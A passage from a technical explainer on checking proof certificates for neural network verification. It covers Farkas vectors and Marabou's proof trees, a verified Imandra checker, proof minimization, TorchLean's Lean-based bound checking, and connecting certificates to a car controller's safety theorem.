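
Like the car's property, this one combines the input and the output. The left side equals the absolute value of x, which is never more than 1, so the property is true.

To describe a violation, let a = f − x and s = 2f − x. This gives two equations:

f − x − a = 0

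2f − x − s = 0

Each variable also has a lower and an upper bound. The input x lies between −1 and 1, f between 0 and 1, and a between 0 and 2. For a violation, s must lie between 1.5 and 3.

The equations and bounds have a solution at x = 0, f = 1, a = 1 and s = 2. This is not a counterexample, because relu(0) is 0, not 1. The solver therefore has to use the constraint f = relu(x), which it does by splitting the problem into two cases. If the unit is inactive, x ≤ 0 and f = 0. If it is active, x ≥ 0 and a = 0.

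Neither case has a solution. The evidence for each is a list of multipliers, one per equation, called a Farkas vector after a lemma about linear inequalities. The checker multiplies each equation by its number, adds the results, and uses the bounds to work out how large the left side can be:

| Case | Multipliers | Sum of the equations | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 and 1 | 2f − x − s = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
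| Active | −1 and 1 | f + a − s = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

A solution would make the left side 0, but the bounds keep it at −0.5 or below. No solution exists in either case, so the property holds.

The checker substitutes the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each variable with a negative one, then tests whether the total is negative. This requires no search. If a faulty solver swapped the two lists of multipliers, the total would be 0.5 in both cases and the checker would reject the certificate.

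If the property were false, no multipliers would pass the check. A counterexample would satisfy all the equations and bounds in one of the two cases. Every weighted sum of the equations would then be 0 at that point, so its largest value within the bounds could not be negative.

Small rounding errors in the multipliers are harmless. With −0.99 instead of −1 in the active case, the sum becomes 1.01f − 0.01x + 0.99a − s, which is at most −0.49. The solver can therefore find the multipliers with fast floating-point arithmetic, as long as the checker calculates exactly.

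### Marabou's proof trees

In a larger network, the solver may have to split each case again on another unit. The certificate is then a tree in which each branching point records a split and each leaf contains a Farkas vector for that branch's case. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce such trees. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first method of producing proofs for network verification by linear programming and case splitting. Marabou can construct the vectors while it solves the linear constraints, so it needs no separate search for them.

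The variable a = f − x lets the solver handle the active case by setting the upper bound of a to 0, instead of adding the equation f = x. All leaves of a tree therefore have the same equations and differ only in their bounds.

Marabou also derives tighter bounds from the ReLU units to reduce the number of splits. For example, if f = relu(b), f ≤ 5 and b ≤ 7, then b ≤ 5, because a larger b would make f larger than 5. Isac and colleagues call such a step a bound tightening lemma. A Farkas vector can justify f ≤ 5, but deriving b ≤ 5 from it needs a separate proof rule, because that step depends on the definition of relu and not only on linear equations.

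Marabou comes with a C++ checker for these proofs. It is far simpler than the solver, but it uses floating-point arithmetic and has no correctness proof. A rounding error could turn a zero or slightly positive total into a negative one, and a programming error could make the checker skip a leaf.

### A verified checker in Imandra

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presented an early version of a checker, written in Imandra, that reads Marabou's proof from a JSON file and rebuilds the tree. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues completed the work with a proof that the checker is sound, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra suits this task because it can both run functions and prove theorems about them, and it calculates with arbitrary-precision numbers.

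In simplified form, with different names, the main function is:

```
let rec check eqs bounds relus tree =
  match tree with
  | Leaf w -> refutes w eqs bounds
  | Node (split, left, right) ->
      let (b1, b2) = narrow bounds split in
      valid split relus
      && check eqs b1 relus left
      && check eqs b2 relus right
```

At a leaf, `refutes` does the calculation from the one-neuron example. At a branching point, `narrow` computes the bounds for the two cases, and `valid` confirms that a split on a ReLU unit matches one of the ReLU constraints in the query.

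The theorem is that if this function returns true, no assignment of numbers satisfies the equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together. The proof is by induction on the tree. For a leaf, it uses the argument about multipliers. For a branching point, Desmartin and colleagues had to prove that every solution of the original problem also solves one of the two cases. This holds for a ReLU unit because its input is either negative or not. Marabou can also split on whether a single variable is at most or at least some number, and those two cases also cover every possibility.

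The full Farkas lemma also says that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The soundness proof doesn't need this converse. If a solver failed to find the multipliers, the engineer would have no certificate, but the checker would still not accept a false one.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on proofs about two kinds of network:

| | Vehicle collision prediction | Robot navigation |
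|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average checking time in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average checking time in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the collision networks and about 900 times as long on the robot networks. Desmartin and colleagues give a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, but they compare Imandra's time with Marabou's solving and checking time combined. They attribute the slowdown mainly to exact arithmetic and to lists, which are easy to reason about but slow for data that is mostly zeros.

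Half a minute is acceptable for a check that an engineer runs once per trained network. The limits on what the checker can handle matter more. Desmartin and colleagues tested only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes and switched off Marabou's bound tightening lemmas, which they describe as key to verifying larger networks. Their checker contains code for these lemmas, but they have not yet proved that code sound.

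The checker supports linear layers and ReLU units. Desmartin and colleagues expect other piecewise-linear functions, such as max pooling, to be relatively easy to add. Sigmoid and tanh units are harder because Marabou approximates them and produces no proof that the approximation is correct. Marabou also produces no certificate for UNSAT verdicts it reaches while simplifying the query, before it starts recording a proof.

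### Reducing the size of the proofs

Each Farkas vector has one entry per equation. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and needs about 600 equations. Isac and colleagues found that Marabou's proofs for these networks averaged about 302,000 vectors, or about 180 million numbers if every zero is stored. Of 180 queries, 57 exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory.

Most of the vectors belong to lemmas that the rest of the proof never uses, because Marabou records each lemma when it derives it, before it is clear whether the lemma will be needed. Isac and colleagues therefore work backwards from each leaf, where the calculation uses only one bound per variable. Their method finds the lemmas that produced those bounds, then the lemmas those depended on, and so on. It deletes the unused lemmas during the solver run, which also saves memory.

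They then remove lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the active case of the one-neuron example, the total is −0.5. Suppose a lemma lowered the upper bound on f from 1.2 to 1. Without the lemma, the total would be 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is still negative, so they can remove the lemma. Removing it may make other lemmas unnecessary.

Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88% on average. It made the solver 7–20% slower on most of them. Three of the benchmarks show the range:

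| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Max pooling and leaky ReLU | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

For the digit networks, which have seven layers of 250 ReLU units, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. On ACAS Xu, a simpler version that only deletes unused lemmas solved 151 of the 180 queries, compared with 123 before, and never ran out of memory.

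These times are for the C++ checker. The Imandra checker would need a soundness proof for the lemmas before it could give the same guarantee for such proofs. This matters for the dosing device, whose network has 192 ReLU units, more than the networks in the Imandra experiments but fewer than those in ACAS Xu.

On one ACAS Xu query, the checker rejected the proof in runs that did not exhaust the memory. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on this query. An UNSAT verdict alone would not have revealed the problem.

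Another way to get a smaller proof is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One part proves that a simplified network has no counterexample, and the other proves that if the simplified network has none, the original has none either.

The simplification removes units whose outputs lie in similar ranges. Suppose two units always produce values between 0.4 and 0.5, and a unit in the next layer adds 3 times one and 2 times the other. Together they contribute between 2 and 2.5. The simplified network omits both units and adds an unknown number from that interval instead, so its possible outputs include the original's output. If all of these possible outputs satisfy the property, so does the original network.

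If the simplified network has a counterexample that the original lacks, the method restores some detail and tries again. CORA would simplify the network, and Marabou would produce the proof about the simplified version. Elboher and colleagues leave implementing and evaluating the method to later work, so nobody yet knows how much smaller these proofs would be in practice.

### Recomputing the bounds in Lean

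Many of the fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, rely mainly on bounds instead of solving linear systems at the leaves of a tree. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check these verifiers' results in Lean. TorchLean is a library for defining, running and verifying networks. It represents a network as a graph of operations such as "multiply by this matrix" and "apply relu", and Lean has a mathematical definition of the function the graph computes.

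The one-neuron example shows what such a certificate has to contain. With intervals alone, x lies between −1 and 1 and relu(x) between 0 and 1, so 2·relu(x) − x could be as large as 3. That is not enough to prove a bound of 1.5. A better method is to bound relu by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the line through its values at the two ends. Therefore

2·relu(x) − x ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

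and the property follows without any split.

For a lower bound, the line αx works with any α between 0 and 1, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. The final bound is valid whichever α is used, but the choice can make it much tighter or looser. In a network with thousands of units, finding good values of α is a large optimisation problem, which α,β-CROWN solves on a graphics processor.

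TorchLean leaves this optimisation to the outside program. The certificate lists the values of α and the bounds claimed for each operation in the network. Lean works through the graph in order and recomputes each bound from the bounds of the operations before it. It accepts a claimed bound only if it is no tighter than the one Lean computes. Finally, Lean checks that the bounds on the output imply the property. If the outside program divided the input region into pieces, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole region.

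It is easy to overestimate what the kernel has proved here. George and colleagues distinguish between theorems, checks that a Lean program carries out, and assumptions about outside software:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds contain the network's true values, for the supported operations | Theorem |
| Translating a restricted class of network programs into graphs preserves their meaning | Theorem |
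| The straight-line bounds are correct | Theorem for some operations |
| The bounds in a particular certificate pass the check | Result of running a Lean program |
| The Python script converts ONNX and VNN-LIB files correctly | Assumption |
| The deployed hardware agrees with Lean's model of 32-bit arithmetic | Assumption |

George and colleagues tried this approach on 30 queries about handwritten digits, in the format of the verification competition. TorchLean's interval bounds proved none of them, and its linear bounds proved 6. An outside optimiser proved 13, but its results count as verified only after Lean has replayed the certificates.

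Even the 6 are not theorems in the sense that the car's safety theorem is, because Lean's kernel could not repeat the calculation. For speed, the program used the computer's own floating-point numbers, and the kernel has no definition of how these behave. The results therefore depend on the compiled program and the processor, as well as on the correctness of the method.

To turn such a result into a theorem, the kernel needs a soundness theorem of the form "if the check returns true, the property holds" and a proof that the check returns true for this certificate. For that proof, the check has to use numbers the kernel can calculate with, such as fractions. TorchLean also includes a bit-level definition of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. In one experiment, a stage of training a controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this definition.

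The same distinction applies to the Imandra checker. Desmartin and colleagues proved once that if the checker accepts a certificate, no solution exists. Each run of the checker is an ordinary computation, and an engineer who compiles it to run outside Imandra also has to trust the compiler.

### How proof assistants use ordinary SMT solvers

Proof assistants have used general SMT solvers for years, with a degree of trust that varies from system to system. Desmartin and colleagues name the Rocq plug-in SMTCoq and the reconstruction of proofs from the solver Z3 as the closest precedents for their work.

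| System | What it does with the solver's answer | Is the solver trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| SMTCoq | Runs a checker, verified in Rocq, on the solver's certificate | No |
| Isabelle's Sledgehammer | Uses the answer to find a proof with Isabelle's own methods | No |
| F* and Dafny | Accept the answer | Yes |

Sledgehammer sends a goal to several outside provers, together with hundreds of lemmas that might help. If a prover finds a proof, it returns the lemmas it used, often only a handful. Isabelle's own proof methods can then usually find a proof from those lemmas, and the kernel checks it.

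This works less well for networks, because even if Isabelle knows which constraints matter, it still has to split into cases and repeat much of Marabou's search. A network certificate therefore has to include the whole tree of case splits, and a verified checker like the one in SMTCoq is a better fit.

F* and Dafny, programming languages with built-in verification, send most of their proof obligations to Z3, so a bug in Z3 could affect almost any result in these systems. Vehicle also accepts a solver's results without checking them, but only for the network properties, which appear as separate axioms or assumptions.

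### From a certificate to the car's safety theorem

Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect their checker to Vehicle through a verified compiler. Until then, the connection requires three things that Vehicle does not provide: a definition of the network in the proof assistant, a checked certificate for each query, and a proof that the certificates imply the exported property.

The proof assistant needs a definition of the network because nobody can prove the property for an opaque function. The definition must contain all the weights, and a tool has to generate it from the ONNX file. George and colleagues cite Brucker and Stell's tools for importing networks into Isabelle and a verified converter for Coq by Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov as work toward this.

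The definition for the dosing device would contain about 9,000 numbers, a moderate amount of data. The car's controller, with over 20,000 nodes, is far larger than any network in the experiments on certificates. An engineer who wanted a certificate for the car would do better to train a smaller controller for the same easy task.

Marabou has to produce a certificate for each of the car's two queries, and the verification cache currently has no place for them. The checker also has to run in the proof assistant that contains the safety proof. Desmartin and colleagues believe that others could repeat their work in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq.

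The remaining proof connects the certificate's equations to the network. In the one-neuron example, suppose some x between −1 and 1 violates the property. Set f = relu(x), a = f − x and s = 2f − x. These numbers satisfy the equations and the ReLU constraint by definition. If they also lie within the bounds, they are a solution, which contradicts the checker's theorem. The property therefore holds for every x in the range.

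The bounds need more care than this suggests. The user specifies the range of x, but Marabou calculates the initial bounds on f and a, and the checker takes them as given. Suppose the inputs range from −0.5 to 1, the query asks for s ≥ 0.9, and a bug sets the upper bound of f to 0.5 instead of 1. With the same multipliers as before, the totals are

0 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 in the inactive case

0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4 in the active case

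The checker would accept the certificate, although x = 1 is a counterexample because it gives s = 1. The proof assistant therefore has to prove the initial bounds as well. A verified interval calculation is enough, and TorchLean's theorem about intervals is the kind of result required. This proof would fail with the wrong bound on f.

Once these parts exist, the final step is short. In Isabelle, `safe` is an assumption of the exported locale `CarSpec`. Suppose `car_net` is the network's definition and `car_net_safe` is the property proved from the certificates. Isabelle can then combine them with the locale:

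```
interpretation car: CarSpec car_net
  by unfold_locales (rule car_net_safe)
```

The `interpretation` command requires a proof that `car_net` satisfies the locale's assumptions, and the second line supplies it. Every theorem in the locale then becomes available for this network without those assumptions. If the locale contains a theorem `stays_on_road`, `car.stays_on_road` is that theorem for the actual controller.

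The safety proof does not change, and an engineer can add the interpretation in a separate file. After retraining, only the definition, the certificates and the proofs that depend on them need regenerating.

The other proof assistants allow a similar arrangement. In Agda, an engineer who has split the safety proof into two modules can replace Vehicle's postulates in the second with `car_net` and its proof. In Imandra, the definition would replace the opaque function and a theorem would replace the axiom. Imandra already has the checker, so it probably needs the least new work.

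Engineers can adopt a partial version sooner by running the Imandra checker on Marabou's certificates and still importing the property into Agda or Rocq as an axiom. This protects against errors in Marabou's search, but not against a wrong initial bound, a wrong query or a mistake in the exported statement, because no proof connects the certificate to the axiom.

### What would still have to be trusted

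With the full connection, Marabou and its numerical libraries would leave the trusted computing base. A mistake in Marabou would leave the engineer without a valid proof, but it would not produce a false theorem. The same would be true of the verification cache, which would only store data for the checker.

Vehicle's query compiler would no longer need to be trusted either. If the compiler wrote a query that missed some violations, the certificate would be valid for that query, but the proof that the certificate implies `safe` would fail.

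The exported property would become an intermediate result. If Vehicle wrote a bound that was too weak, the safety proof would fail, and if it wrote one that the network does not satisfy, the proof of `car_net_safe` would fail. This would expose the missing brackets in the printed Rocq file.

The engineer would no longer have to trust Marabou's ONNX reader, but would have to trust the tool that writes the network's definition from the ONNX file. If that tool swapped the two inputs, for example, the engineer could prove a correct theorem about a different network. A verified converter would reduce this risk, but its proof would need a formal semantics, which ONNX still lacks.

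The kernel, the model of the road and the wind, and the definition of being on the road would also remain. So would any exported definition that describes the car's software, such as the formula that rescales the readings.

Finally, the theorem would be about a network that uses exact arithmetic. A proof about 32-bit arithmetic could match the car's computer more closely, but George and colleagues still have to assume that the hardware follows their definition of that arithmetic, so the engineer would still need a safety margin for rounding.
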